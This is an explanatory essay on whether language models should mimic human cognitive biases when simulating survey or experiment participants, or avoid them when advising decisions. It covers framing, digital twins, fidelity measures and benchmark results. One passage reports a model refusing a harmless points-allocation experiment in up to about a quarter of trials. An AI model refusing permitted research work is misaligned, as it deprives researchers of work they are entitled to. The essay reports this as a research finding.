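# Should a language model share human biases? Conflicting targets for simulating people and for aiding decisions

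## Why do the two uses want opposite things from a model?

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that answers a written prompt with more text. In the *simulator role*, researchers use a model to produce the answers that people would give, errors included. In the *decision-aid role*, people use a model to help them judge or choose well. *Cognitive biases* are systematic departures of judgement or choice from a stated rule for the right answer. (Social prejudice, the other common meaning of "bias" in writing about AI, is a separate subject.) A good simulator reproduces a cognitive bias as strongly as people show it, while a good decision aid is usually free of it.

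### Two uses in 2026

Some pollsters and social scientists are trying language models as simulators of people. They use *silicon samples*, sets of model-generated answers, in place of or alongside answers from human participants. Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, tested this in 2026 by giving each human respondent in three surveys from January, March and April a "digital twin" (Pew Research Center, *Methodology*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 answered the same questions under a *persona*, a description of a person with that respondent's characteristics. The January survey alone required 6,700 twins. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports an average gap of 12 percentage points between synthetic and human results over nearly 300 questions.

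Much of the appeal of simulating people with a language model is that it is fast and cheap. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) ran five simulated experiments in minutes for a trivial sum. They think the most obvious use of such simulations is to pilot studies with real people. One of their experiments tested for status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whichever option is presented as the current arrangement. Some models showed it strongly and others barely did. Where the bias appeared, they counted it as agreement with the human result.

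Many more people use models to help with decisions than to simulate people. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reported a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults in which 49% used chatbots. One in five adults used them for medical advice, and 38% of employed adults used them for tasks at work. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reported that people use chatbots to make sense of lab results, attempt a diagnosis and decide whether to see a doctor. A typical worried layperson's answer would not help someone with chest pain make that last decision.

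Two survey questions show how the two uses can conflict. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026) compared the answers of US adults and synthetic respondents to questions about the First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that protects speech and the press. Among adults, 52% knew that it guarantees freedom of the press, compared with 98% of synthetic respondents. That 98% is excellent for a citizen who wants to learn the answer, but it is a 46-point error for a pollster who wants to learn what citizens know. On the other question, only 33% of adults and 30% of synthetic respondents knew that the Constitution does not protect the press from interference by private companies. The synthetic result is close to perfect for polling, but a model that answered citizens' questions this way would not give most of them the right answer.

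Missing knowledge is a simple kind of error, though, not a cognitive bias. The conflict is easier to measure when people have all the facts but the wording of the question changes their answer.

### The Asian disease problem

The best-known case is from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), which asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States expects an unusual Asian disease to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes against it. One group read the programmes described in terms of lives saved, and another read them described in terms of deaths.

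| Wording | Sure option | Gamble | Chose the sure option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 people live | 1/3 chance that all 600 live, 2/3 chance that nobody does | 72% |
| Deaths (155 students) | 400 people die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do | 22% |

The two rows describe the same programmes, since 400 deaths among 600 people leave 200 alive. The options within each row also have the same *expected value*, which is the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability. The gamble's expected value is 1/3 × 600 + 2/3 × 0 = 200 lives saved, the same as the sure option's.

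We need a *normative standard*, a rule that defines the right answer, to call the result a bias. Bayes' law is such a rule for revising beliefs from evidence, and expected utility theory is one for choices under risk. Maximising expected lives saved can't be the standard here because the options have the same expected number. Tversky and Kahneman relied on a weaker rule, that a preference between two options should not reverse when only the description changes. A student who would take the sure option under both wordings follows this rule, as does one who would gamble under both. Scholars dispute the standard for some other biases, but this one is comparatively hard to reject.

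The students' answers are the *human baseline*, the measured behaviour of a named human population on the same task. The *bias effect* is the change in answers caused by a feature that is irrelevant under the standard. Here that feature is the wording, and the effect is 72% minus 22%, or 50 percentage points. Each student saw only one version, so the experiment could not show any individual giving contradictory answers. But if the two groups were alike, at least about half of the students would have chosen differently had they read the other version. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

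They explained this with prospect theory, a descriptive account in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further unit counts for less than the one before. Saving 200 people then feels more than a third as good as saving 600, which favours the sure option. Losing 400 feels more than two thirds as bad as losing 600, which favours the gamble. People also tend to underweight moderate and high probabilities, which strengthens both preferences.

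### A target of fifty points and a target of zero

Suppose a psychologist wants a silicon sample of those students. The model's answers should shift by 50 points between the wordings, and a model that ignored the wording would hide the effect under study. Now suppose a health official asks the same model which programme to fund. The answer she gets should not depend on whether an aide wrote "saved" or "die" in the briefing, so the target shift is zero.

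The zero target matters for practical advice as well as textbook puzzles. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, education and careers, and legal or consumer rights. They stated each probability in two equivalent ways, such as a 60% chance of a good outcome or a 40% chance of missing it. Across seven models, the recommendation changed between "yes", "no" and "uncertain" in 32.4% of matched cases. Reversals between "yes" and "no" were rare, at 0.63%. The most common change was from "uncertain" under the favourable wording to "no" under the unfavourable one. This is a smaller change than a reversal, but a patient deciding on a treatment could well act on it.

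The psychologist and the official may send the disease problem in exactly the same words, so the model may be unable to tell who is asking. If it shows the same bias effect *b* in both roles, expressed as a fraction with the students' effect at 0.5, its squared error is (*b* − 0.5)² as a simulator and *b*² as an aid. The sum of these errors is smallest at *b* = 0.25, where its slope, 2(*b* − 0.5) + 2*b* = 4*b* − 1, is zero.

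| Effect *b* | Squared error as simulator | Squared error as aid | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The winning compromise works badly for both uses. A researcher who planned an experiment around a simulated effect of 25 points, when the true effect is 50, would recruit four or five times as many participants as the study needs. At least 25 of every 100 people seeking advice would get a different recommendation only because of the wording.

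Different weights move the compromise but still leave errors for both sets of users. If simulation made up 80% of a model's use, the best single effect would be 0.4, ten points too small for the researchers and forty points too large for everyone else. A middle value looks best partly because the errors are squared, which penalizes large misses more than small ones. With equally weighted absolute errors, |*b* − 0.5| + |*b*| is 0.5 for every *b* from 0 to 0.5, so changing *b* within that range only moves error from one set of users to the other.

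The two stages of a model's training may favour different uses. Developers first train a model only to predict text, which produces a *base model*. They then train it further to follow instructions and to give answers that score well with human raters, or with reward models built to score as those raters would. This produces a *post-trained model*, which some papers call "aligned"; familiar chatbots are post-trained models. Prediction plausibly favours simulation, since people wrote the text and left their errors in it, and post-training plausibly favours good advice, but neither guarantees that result. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, observe that nobody explicitly designed these models to maximise expected payoff, that the models need not behave like people either, and that the net effect of the mixed training on their choices is unclear.

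### Where the two targets agree

The two uses conflict only as much as people depart from the standard. If the human effect is *h* instead of 0.5, the best compromise is a model with an effect of *h*/2, which leaves an error of *h*/2 in each role. When most people already follow the standard, *h* is near zero and one model can serve both uses.

Tversky and Kahneman offered 150 people two choices side by side. One was between (A) a sure gain of $240 and (B) a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the other was between (C) a sure loss of $750 and (D) a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The most popular combination, picked by 73%, was A with D. Together, A and D give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760, while B and C give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. B with C is therefore $10 better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman presented the combinations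 with the amounts already added up, all 86 respondents chose the better one.

In the added-up version, a faithful simulator and a sound adviser give the same answer. When the packages are split into separate choices, the simulator should pick the inferior combination 73% of the time and the adviser should never pick it. The money at stake is the same in both versions, so the size of the conflict depends on how people respond to the task as it is presented, and can't be inferred from the name of a bias or the payoffs of a gamble.

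The same logic applies to a whole set of tasks. Ge and colleagues compared models with two references, the choices of 360 US participants and the calculated choices of an agent that always maximises expected payoff. Across all versions of the tasks, the two references correlated at only 0.14. The researchers say this is probably because they picked gambles that bring out human departures from maximising payoff. With a correlation that low, no pattern of answers could correlate above about 0.76 with both references. On easier gambles, where people mostly take the better bet, that limit would rise towards 1.

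### Targets, role cues and unlabelled scores

Both targets assumed above need to be justified. Anyone building a simulator has to choose which population to simulate and which features of its answers to reproduce, an issue the first silicon-sample papers already raised. Many different patterns of individual answers can produce the same average effect of 50 points. For a decision aid, the designer has to decide which human tendencies are mistakes. Always preferring to save 200 lives for certain is cautious but consistent, so an adviser that argued people out of it would be imposing a greater willingness to take risks.

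The sum also used a single *b* for both roles. A *role cue*, which sets the role the model is in, might allow a different *b* for each. It could be an instruction, a persona, a control setting or a separate set of weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). If the cue worked perfectly, the effect could be 0.5 for the psychologist and zero for the official, and the conflict would vanish. Whether cues work that well has to be tested, and Pew's results give some reason for caution. Pew gave every twin a persona and also told the model that respondents could realistically not know about some topics or get facts wrong. On opinion questions with a "not sure" option, people chose that option 16% of the time and the twins 4%. This looks like *carry-over*, which is behaviour suited to one role that appears when the model is meant to be in the other, but results from one model under one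 set of instructions can't establish how general it is.

Many tests don't indicate whether the model should simulate people or aid a decision, so the score can be judged by either standard. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave six models from 2024 and 2025 a close variant of the disease problem and three similar scenarios, without assigning them a role. When the models had only the scenario to read, the share of safe choices was 27 to 79 percentage points lower under the loss wording. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the smallest gap, 27 points, so it ranks first as a decision aid on this test. GPT-4o ranks first as a simulator of the 1981 students because its gap of 41 points was the closest to their 50.

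Even that second ranking depends on the choice of baseline. Chandramouli and Gernand also surveyed 198 students and found a 19-point gap in decisions made after reading little or no extra information. Gemini's gap is the closest of the six to that figure in both roles. This comparison is exploratory, because the students saw different topics under each wording and always saw the gain scenarios first. The 1981 figure isn't an exact match either, because it comes from one scenario, while the models' gaps are averaged over four.

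Researchers who study bias in models often settle whether a model should share human biases by choosing which end of their scale counts as better. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models on eight biases and reported a "bias resistance" score, on which higher is better. They cite the spread of systems that "support or simulate" human judgement as a reason for the work. But a system meant to simulate human judgement would fail if it scored perfectly on a bias that people have.

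## What counts as reproducing a human bias faithfully?

A score for the simulator role should rise as a model's answers get closer to the human baseline. This closeness, the model's *fidelity*, has several parts. One model might lean towards the sure option when the disease problem mentions lives saved, as people do, but much less strongly. Another might match the students' 72% and 22% exactly but fail to predict which students chose which option.

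### Five tests

| Test | What has to match | Simple measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direction | Which way the bias moves answers | Sign of the effect |
| Size | How far it moves them | Model's effect minus human effect |
| Spread | How much the answers vary | Distance between the two distributions |
| Differences between people | Which groups and individuals give which answers | Correlation across people, or share of the noise ceiling |
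| Transfer | All of the above, on new items | The same measures, with new human answers |

Matching the direction of a human bias is a weak test. A model with an effect of 2 points passes when the human effect is 50, and a model whose answers shifted at random would pass half the time. The measure for size is *b* − *h*, the model's effect minus the human effect, which is −48 points in the first example.

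Spread needs a separate test when a question has more than two possible answers. With only two, the share that picks one option determines the share that picks the other. Suppose half of a human sample answers 2 on a seven-point scale and half answers 6, while every simulated answer is 4. Both averages are 4. A simple distance between the distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences in share at each answer. Here it is (0.5 + 0.5 + 1)/2 = 1, the maximum, because the two sets of answers don't overlap. The ratio of the simulated standard deviation to the human one is a rougher measure, which is 0 here and 1 when the spreads are equal.

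A silicon sample with too little spread can lead researchers to recruit too few people for a real experiment, even if it gets the effect right. The number of participants an experiment needs is roughly proportional to (σ/*d*)², where *d* is the difference between the two conditions and σ is the standard deviation of the answers. If the silicon sample has the right *d* but half the right σ, the researchers would recruit a quarter of the people they need.

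Simulated answers can also have the right distribution but be matched to the wrong people. If a model answers once for each participant, researchers can check the matching by correlating simulated and real answers across participants. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how correlation differs from closeness with an example in which two people rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Simulated answers of 3 and 3 or of 3 and 5 would each be off by one point, but only 3 and 5 put the two people in the right order. The average of 3 and 5 is still one point too high, so a model's answers can correlate well with the real ones and be the wrong size.

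People aren't fully consistent, so it's unfair to expect a simulator to predict them perfectly. The *noise ceiling* is how well people's answers agree with their own answers to the same questions on another occasion. Dividing a model's accuracy by the noise ceiling gives the share of the ceiling that the model reaches.

For many classic biases, though, individual answers can't show who is biased, because each person sees only one version of the question. Even if a simulator predicted every student's choice in the disease experiment, we couldn't check whether it had identified the right students as susceptible. Checking would require an experiment in which each person answers both versions, and people may notice the repetition.

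Transfer to new items matters because simulation is most valuable for questions that nobody has yet put to people. Testing it requires new human answers as well as new items, since people may not show the bias on the new items either. In *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) built software that reruns published studies on language models. They see it as a tool for checking procedures and prototyping, and think researchers must establish that the model's answers correspond to human ones to support any claim about people.

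### The first silicon samples

Early work on silicon samples covered only some of these tests. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) introduced *algorithmic fidelity*, the degree to which relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those in human subgroups. They wrote a short first-person backstory for each real participant in several US surveys and had GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, continue the text with an answer.

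Argyle and colleagues proposed four criteria. Readers should be unable to tell the model's text from human text, and should be able to infer the backstory from it. The model's answers should follow naturally from the backstory. The relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour should match those in human data. They deliberately set no numerical thresholds, and asked for repeated support across data sources, measures and groups.

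GPT-3 did well by these criteria. Judges took 61.7% of human word lists about the two US parties to be human, and 61.2% of GPT-3's. The correlation between simulated and reported presidential votes was 0.90 for 2012, 0.92 for 2016 and 0.94 for 2020. (This was a tetrachoric correlation, which treats each either-or answer as the visible side of a continuous leaning.)

But the backstories included party identification, which makes a strong Republican's vote easy to guess. Among strong partisans, the correlation was 0.99 or higher in all three elections. Among independents, it was 0.31, 0.41 and 0.02 in turn. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on people whose vote was easy to guess from the prompt. None of the studies tested a cognitive bias.

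Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) moved from surveys to experiments in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*. In their *Turing Experiment*, a model simulates a whole sample of study participants, rather than a single person as in the Turing test, and researchers compare the outcome with the human result. The simulated participants differed only in title and surname, such as "Ms. Olson".

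One experiment simulated the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The largest of five models almost always accepted half or more and rarely accepted $0 or $1, which is close to what people do. Smaller models accepted at about the same rate whatever the offer. In a simulation of Milgram's obedience study, where an experimenter orders participants to give a stranger electric shocks, 75 of 100 simulated participants obeyed to the end, compared with 26 of 40 people (65%) in Milgram's own study. Because that sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the human rate runs from about 50% to 78%, so this baseline can't establish a match closer than ten points.

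Crowds are often accurate on average although their members disagree. When 787 people guessed the weight of an ox in a study that Francis Galton published in 1907, the median was 9 pounds off and the middle half of the guesses spanned 74 pounds. Aher and colleagues asked their models five general-knowledge questions with numerical answers, taken from a later human study. With text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4, the median simulated answer was exactly right and the middle half of the answers were identical. Most of text-davinci-003's simulated participants gave the exact melting point of aluminium. Aher and colleagues called this a "hyper-accuracy distortion" and suspected that post-training had caused it. Such models would be excellent for looking up facts, but they fail the spread test almost completely.

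### Digital twins

Later researchers gave the model a two-hour interview with each person rather than just a surname. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) simulated 1,052 Americans this way. On the General Social Survey, a long-running US questionnaire, the simulations matched participants' answers 85% as accurately as participants matched their own answers two weeks later.

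In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) produced a public dataset of the same kind. They asked 2,058 US participants 500 questions in early 2025, including 16 well-known experiments on biases. Two to four weeks later, they repeated those experiments and a pricing task, with everyone in the same condition as before. They scored agreement as 100% for identical answers and 0% for answers at opposite ends of the scale. Participants' agreement with their own earlier answers was 81.72%. Agreement between participants and twins built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini was 71.72%, about 88% as high.

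That sounds better than it is, because random guessing scored 59.17%, which is already 72% of the ceiling. Above the level of guessing, the twins covered 12.55 of the 22.55 available points, or 56%. A share of the noise ceiling is hard to interpret without the score for random guessing.

The average also hides some very large misses. In one experiment, participants could accept or refuse a vaccine that carries a 5% risk of death but prevents a flu that carries a 10% risk. Refusing it is an example of *omission bias*, a preference for a harm caused by doing nothing over a smaller harm caused by acting. The human refusal rate was very stable, at 45.1% the first time and 44.8% the second, but only 4.0% of the twins refused.

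Peng and colleagues then invited the same people back for 19 new studies between April and June 2025. The studies measured 164 outcomes, from willingness to share an article to views on hiring algorithms. The researchers, mainly using GPT-4.1, compared twins built from a person's full set of earlier answers with simpler alternatives.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
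| --- | --- | --- |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Nearly all of the accuracy came from the model's general knowledge of how people answer. Adding the 500 answers improved the correlation, but only to about 0.2, and it stayed at or below 0.232 with other settings and models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. With the range of possible answers scaled to 1, twins given the 500 answers differed by an average of 0.132 from twins given only demographic information and 0.252 from the actual people. Their answers also varied less than people's, with a smaller standard deviation on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.

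A twin with a correlation of 0.2 is a poor copy of a person, but some of this shortfall may be due to the data rather than the language model. People's earlier answers may not contain enough information to make a good copy. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional prediction program on the same background information and real answers to each new question. Even with answers from 650 people, its correlation stayed below 0.29.

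Other studies report much higher correlations, often because they correlate answers across questions for each person instead of across people. A model can do well on this measure without distinguishing between people, by knowing which statements nearly everybody agrees with. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated both versions for six models on the Twin-2K-500 experiments. The correlations within each person were medium to large, but most correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no higher than random answers could produce.

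Zhang and Ma also counted how many of the 16 bias effects each model reproduced. Five models reproduced between 5 and 7, and DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11. In every model except V4-Flash, the twins got even the direction wrong for the *sunk cost* effect, in which people persist with something because they have already paid for it.

### Simulation or recognition?

A match with the human result is weaker evidence when the experiment is famous. Textbooks and websites describe the disease problem and report the percentage of people who chose each option, and models have almost certainly trained on some of those descriptions. A model could therefore give the published answer without any general ability to predict how people respond to wording. That would not help a researcher piloting a new experiment, which has no published answer to recall.

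Aher and colleagues anticipated this problem and wrote new versions of three of their four experiments. Peng and colleagues found more direct signs of it. Their twins showed a strong *default effect*, a tendency to stay with the preselected option, in a classic version of the task but didn't reproduce it in a new version. Recall would produce this pattern, but the result doesn't prove recall, because the two versions differed in more than how well known they were.

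A language model can also fail to show a human bias because it knows the correct answer. *Anchoring* is the pull of an arbitrary number on a later estimate. Toubia and colleagues gave each person a high or low number to consider, then asked about the height of the tallest redwood and the number of African countries in the United Nations. People anchored on both questions. The language-model twins anchored on the redwood question, but 98.8% of them gave the correct number of countries, 54, and the anchor had no effect.

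### PsyAgentBench

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) designed a benchmark, PsyAgentBench, to separate these possibilities. Each classic experiment appears in a named form, where the prompt names the effect under study, and an unnamed form, where the same task looks like a routine exercise. Each also appears with its textbook content and with invented content that has the same structure. For example, the invented version of a line-length task uses strings of made-up symbols.

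Bose crossed these four combinations with three persona conditions: no persona, one that described the model as "warm, cooperative" and keen on group harmony, and one that described it as "skeptical, independent-minded, and comfortable disagreeing with others". The released data contain 41,904 trials from seven experiments, two of which Bose judged to have failed as tests. The table gives results from four of the five usable experiments for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with no persona. The human figures are Bose's summaries of published studies.

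| Task | People | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asch conformity, % of trials | 37 | 0 | 83.3 | 0 | 39.2 |
| Anchoring index | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Framing effect, points | 50 | 2.0 | 61.9 | 1.9 | 78.7 |
| Sunk cost effect, points | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Asch's conformity experiment, a participant judges which of three lines matches a reference line after several actors give the same wrong answer. Bose replaced the actors with scripted replies in a shared transcript. gpt-oss-120B conformed in 83.3% of trials when the prompt named the experiment, more than twice the human rate, but never conformed when the prompt didn't name it. Some of the conforming replies stated the correct answer before giving the group's, so those errors weren't simply misjudgments of the lines.

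The unnamed textbook version produced no conformity, so familiar content alone was evidently not enough, and the name made the difference. The model may have connected the name with the published result and acted it out, or the phrase "Asch conformity experiment" may work as a plain instruction to conform. Bose raises both explanations and suggests giving a task the wrong name to see which effect appears, which would help to tell them apart. Nobody has run this test on this benchmark yet.

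A single good match can be misleading. The model's 39.2% in the named version with invented content is very close to the human 37%, but the same model scores 0% or 83.3% when the label or the content changes. Without a persona, two Llama models from Meta barely conformed, whether or not the experiment was named. With the agreeable persona and the experiment named, the larger one, Llama 3.3 70B, conformed in 46.2% of textbook trials, which might pass for a fair replication, but in only 3.8% of trials with invented content. Under the same conditions, gpt-oss-120B went from 96.7% to 85.8%, so its conformity depended much less on the familiar lines.

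Anchoring followed a different pattern. An index of 0 means the anchor has no influence, and 1 means the estimate moves all the way with it. The model ignored the anchor on facts it knew and more or less repeated it on invented quantities, whether or not the prompt named the effect. The second result may not be a bias, because the anchor was the only information available about a quantity that doesn't exist. People know a little about many things and let the anchor pull them part of the way. A test with equal numbers of known and invented quantities could give an average index near the human value of 0.49 even if the model didn't behave like a person on any item.

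The framing effect, like conformity, appeared only with the name, but it was larger on invented content, which memory of the textbook percentages can't explain. The model might still have learned that people in framing experiments switch their choices between wordings, and applied that to new material. Not all models show a near-zero effect without the name. The six that Chandramouli and Gernand tested all showed sizeable gaps without being assigned a role. In Bose's named trials, the one sentence assigning a disagreeable persona was enough to reverse the framing effect, to −31.9 points on the textbook problem and −45.6 on the invented one, so the model failed on direction.

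The sunk cost effect never exceeded about two points under any label, content or persona. The prompts stated outright that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project would be more cost-effective. This may have made the task too easy to detect a weak effect, although people in the published studies show a gap of about 35 points.

The fifth experiment asked the model to divide points between members of arbitrary groups, a situation in which people tend to favour their own group. The main result was that the model often refused. With no persona, it refused 14.4% of the time on the unnamed textbook version and 23.8% on the named one. With invented groups, naming the experiment cut refusals from 19.4% to 10.0%. With either persona, the model refused less than 5% of the time in every version. When it answered, it favoured its own group somewhat if the prompt named the experiment,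 but the comparison is unreliable because each condition had lost a different set of answers. Bose's software at first recorded the refusals as formatting errors. Refusals could easily go unnoticed in the same way in a fidelity score that drops unreadable replies.

One of the two failed experiments shows how too little variation between a model's answers can reverse a measured bias. People tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions, which psychologists call the *false consensus* effect. Bose had the model state a preference and estimate how many others would share it, then compared that estimate with the actual share across repeated runs. Runs of one model agree with each other far more than people do, so the actual share was very high and the estimates looked too low, which is the opposite of the human effect.

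PsyAgentBench is better evidence that these patterns can occur than that they are common. It is the work of one independent researcher, and four of the five tasks ran only on gpt-oss-120B. Each task had just one textbook version and one invented version. The personas partly describe the behaviour being tested, so a model told that it is comfortable disagreeing with others may just be following instructions when it disagrees. The study also had no new human participants, so we don't know how often people would conform when judging strings of made-up symbols. The invented versions can therefore show that a model's behaviour changes, but not whether people's would too.

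### Which people, and when?

All of these measures compare a model with a human result, and the original study may no longer provide the right one. In 1973, Kahneman and Tversky reported that people largely ignored base rates. Participants who read a description of a man judged him equally likely to be an engineer whether engineers made up 30% or 70% of the group he came from. When Toubia and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025, participants took the base rate into account both times they answered. A model that ignored base rates would match the 1973 result but would not accurately simulate people like those in the 2025 study.

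The other ten experiments in which different people saw different versions all replicated in direction, as did nearly all of the results from experiments in which everyone saw the same questions. Most of the classic biases are therefore still there to simulate, at least among American adults who take online surveys. Their size is less certain, partly because researchers measure them on different scales. Toubia and colleagues measured framing with a six-point preference rating, whereas Tversky and Kahneman had used a choice between two options, so Toubia's twins should not be expected to reproduce the 1981 gap of 50 points. Zhang and Ma avoided both problems by comparing their models with the 2025 participants instead of the original studies.

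Zhang and Ma tested whether stating the date in a prompt makes a model answer as people did at that time. They used answers from a US survey of August 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and supplied the correct date, a wrong date, background on the pandemic, or an invented pandemic. For three of four models, accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point across all versions. The models usually identified the date correctly when asked, but it made little difference to their answers. However, the prompts already contained other answers that each person had given around the same time, which may have left little for the date to add. A researcher who has only a date and a few demographic facts can't assume that the model will answer as people did in that year.

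## Which human deviations should a decision aid remove?

Experiments alone cannot settle which human tendencies are mistakes that a decision aid should correct. Removing a bias could mean correcting a false belief, reconciling two conflicting choices, or changing how much risk someone is willing to take. Correcting a false belief nearly always helps, but changing someone's attitude to risk may replace their values with the designer's.

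### Beliefs, conflicting choices and attitudes

Suppose 10 in every 1,000 people screened have a disease. The test detects 9 of them, but it also gives a false alarm to 99 of the 990 healthy people. Of the 108 people who test positive, 9 are ill, so a woman with a positive result has about an 8% chance of having the disease. If she neglects the *base rate*, which is how common the disease is among the people screened, she may put her chance at 90% because the test detects 90% of cases. Correcting her serves her own aims, because she is more likely to get whatever she wants from treatment if she knows the right figure. But the decision aid needs the right base rate. If she took the test because she had symptoms, she isn't typical of the people screened, and 8% may be far too low.

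Some choices are mistakes in an equally clear sense. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) gives the example of energy suppliers that sell exactly the same product under different tariffs. When the tariffs are complicated, customers often fail to pick the cheapest. An aid can rank the tariffs by price, and it's safe to assume a customer would rather pay less for the same energy.

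Many inconsistent choices have no such ranking. Infante and colleagues discuss a 1990 experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others received the mug first and then decided whether to sell it back for the same sums. Students in both groups would leave with either a mug or money. The median valuation was $3.12 among those choosing and $7.12 among those selling. Being given the mug hardly seems a good reason to value it at more than twice as much, but the gap doesn't show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high. An aid could make the choices consistent by using the midpoint, $5.12, for everyone, but that value would be no better justified than the other two.

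The disease problem leaves the same gap, since a person can consistently choose either programme. An aid that points out the conflict between their answers and lets them decide which to change helps them by their own standards, but an aid that picks for them may override the answer they would have kept.

Other departures from a textbook standard may reflect what the person wants. In the ultimatum game, someone who turns down $1 out of $10 ends up poorer, which is an error if she cares only about money. If she would rather have nothing than accept an insulting split, advising her to take the dollar would be wrong. Whether loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain, is an error depends on how the person will feel after the loss. A seller who will miss her mug for weeks has a reason to ask for more, but if she will have forgotten it by the evening, she has misjudged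 her own feelings, and a decision aid could usefully tell her so.

Impatience can be an attitude or an inconsistency. Someone who prefers $100 today to $110 next week may value having money soon. But if she also prefers $110 in 53 weeks to $100 in 52, and her tastes stay the same, she will want to reverse that second choice after 52 weeks. A decision aid can help her plan by warning her about the reversal, but if it tells her to wait in both cases, it is deciding how patient she ought to be.

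It is harder to decide whether an aid should remove *ambiguity aversion*, a dislike of unknown odds. Given one urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and another with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix, many people would rather bet on the first, whichever colour wins. No estimate of the unknown mix can justify this, since red and black can't both have a chance below 50%. An aid could also point out that tossing a coin to pick the colour makes the odds at the unknown urn even. Some people would then change their minds. The rest are mistaken under expected utility theory, but they may understand these arguments and still prefer to know the odds.

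### Rabin's calibration theorem

Even a mild dislike of risk is difficult to classify. Suppose a woman would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich or poor she was. This modest caution has an absurd consequence under expected utility theory. Rabin (2000) proved in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* that if each extra dollar is worth no more to her than the one before, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

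The proof relies mainly on a geometric series. If the last $100 she owns is worth one unit to her, the next $110 must be worth less than one unit, because she refuses the bet. If she already had that $110, she would refuse the bet again, so a second $110 must be worth less than the last $100 of the first $110. That $100 is worth at most 10/11 of the first $110. Each further $110 is likewise worth less than 10/11 of the one before. However much she wins, the total value stays below 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …, which adds up to 11 units.

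Unlike gains, losses matter more to her as they add up. The first $200 she loses is worth at least 2 units to her. She would still refuse the bet after losing that $200, so the next $100 she could lose is worth more to her than the $110 she could win, and therefore at least 1.1 times as much as the first $100 she lost. The same argument applies after each further $200 loss, so each $200 is worth at least 1.1 times as much to her as the $200 before. Losing $1,000 therefore takes away at least 2 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + 1.1³ + 1.1⁴), or about 12.2 units, which is more than any prize is worth to her.

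Even if she would start accepting the small bet once she was $10,000 richer, by the same arithmetic she would still refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $700,000. The argument therefore doesn't depend on what she would do as a billionaire.

Hardly anyone would refuse that, so either expected utility is the wrong standard or refusing the small bet is a mistake. If the refusal is the mistake, someone who accepts sensible large risks should care very little about $100 either way, and should take the bet for its expected gain of $5. On this view, her mistake is judging the bet alone instead of as one of many risks in her life. Tversky and Kahneman's respondents similarly chose worse when they faced two gambles separately than when they saw the amounts added up. An aid built on this view would try to persuade her to take the bet.

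Others take the absurd result as evidence against the standard. Rabin thought loss aversion was the likely explanation. Suppose she counts every dollar lost as two. The $100 loss in the small bet then counts as $200, against a gain of $110, so she refuses the bet at any level of wealth. But she would risk $1,000 for an even chance of winning anything above $2,000. Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, describes a related reply by the economists Cox and Sadiraj. They argue that the problem arises if utility depends on total wealth, but not if it depends on income, such as the gain or loss from the bet.

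This makes her caution reasonable, but also dependent on how the choice is described. Suppose she is given $100 and then offered a choice between keeping it and taking an even chance of ending up with $0 or $210. This is the same bet as before. She refuses it if she already thinks of the $100 as hers. But if she thinks of all the money as winnings, she has no losses to count double, so she prefers the bet's average of $105 to a sure $100. Her attitude to losses produces this framing effect, so a decision aid can't always remove the inconsistency without changing the attitude.

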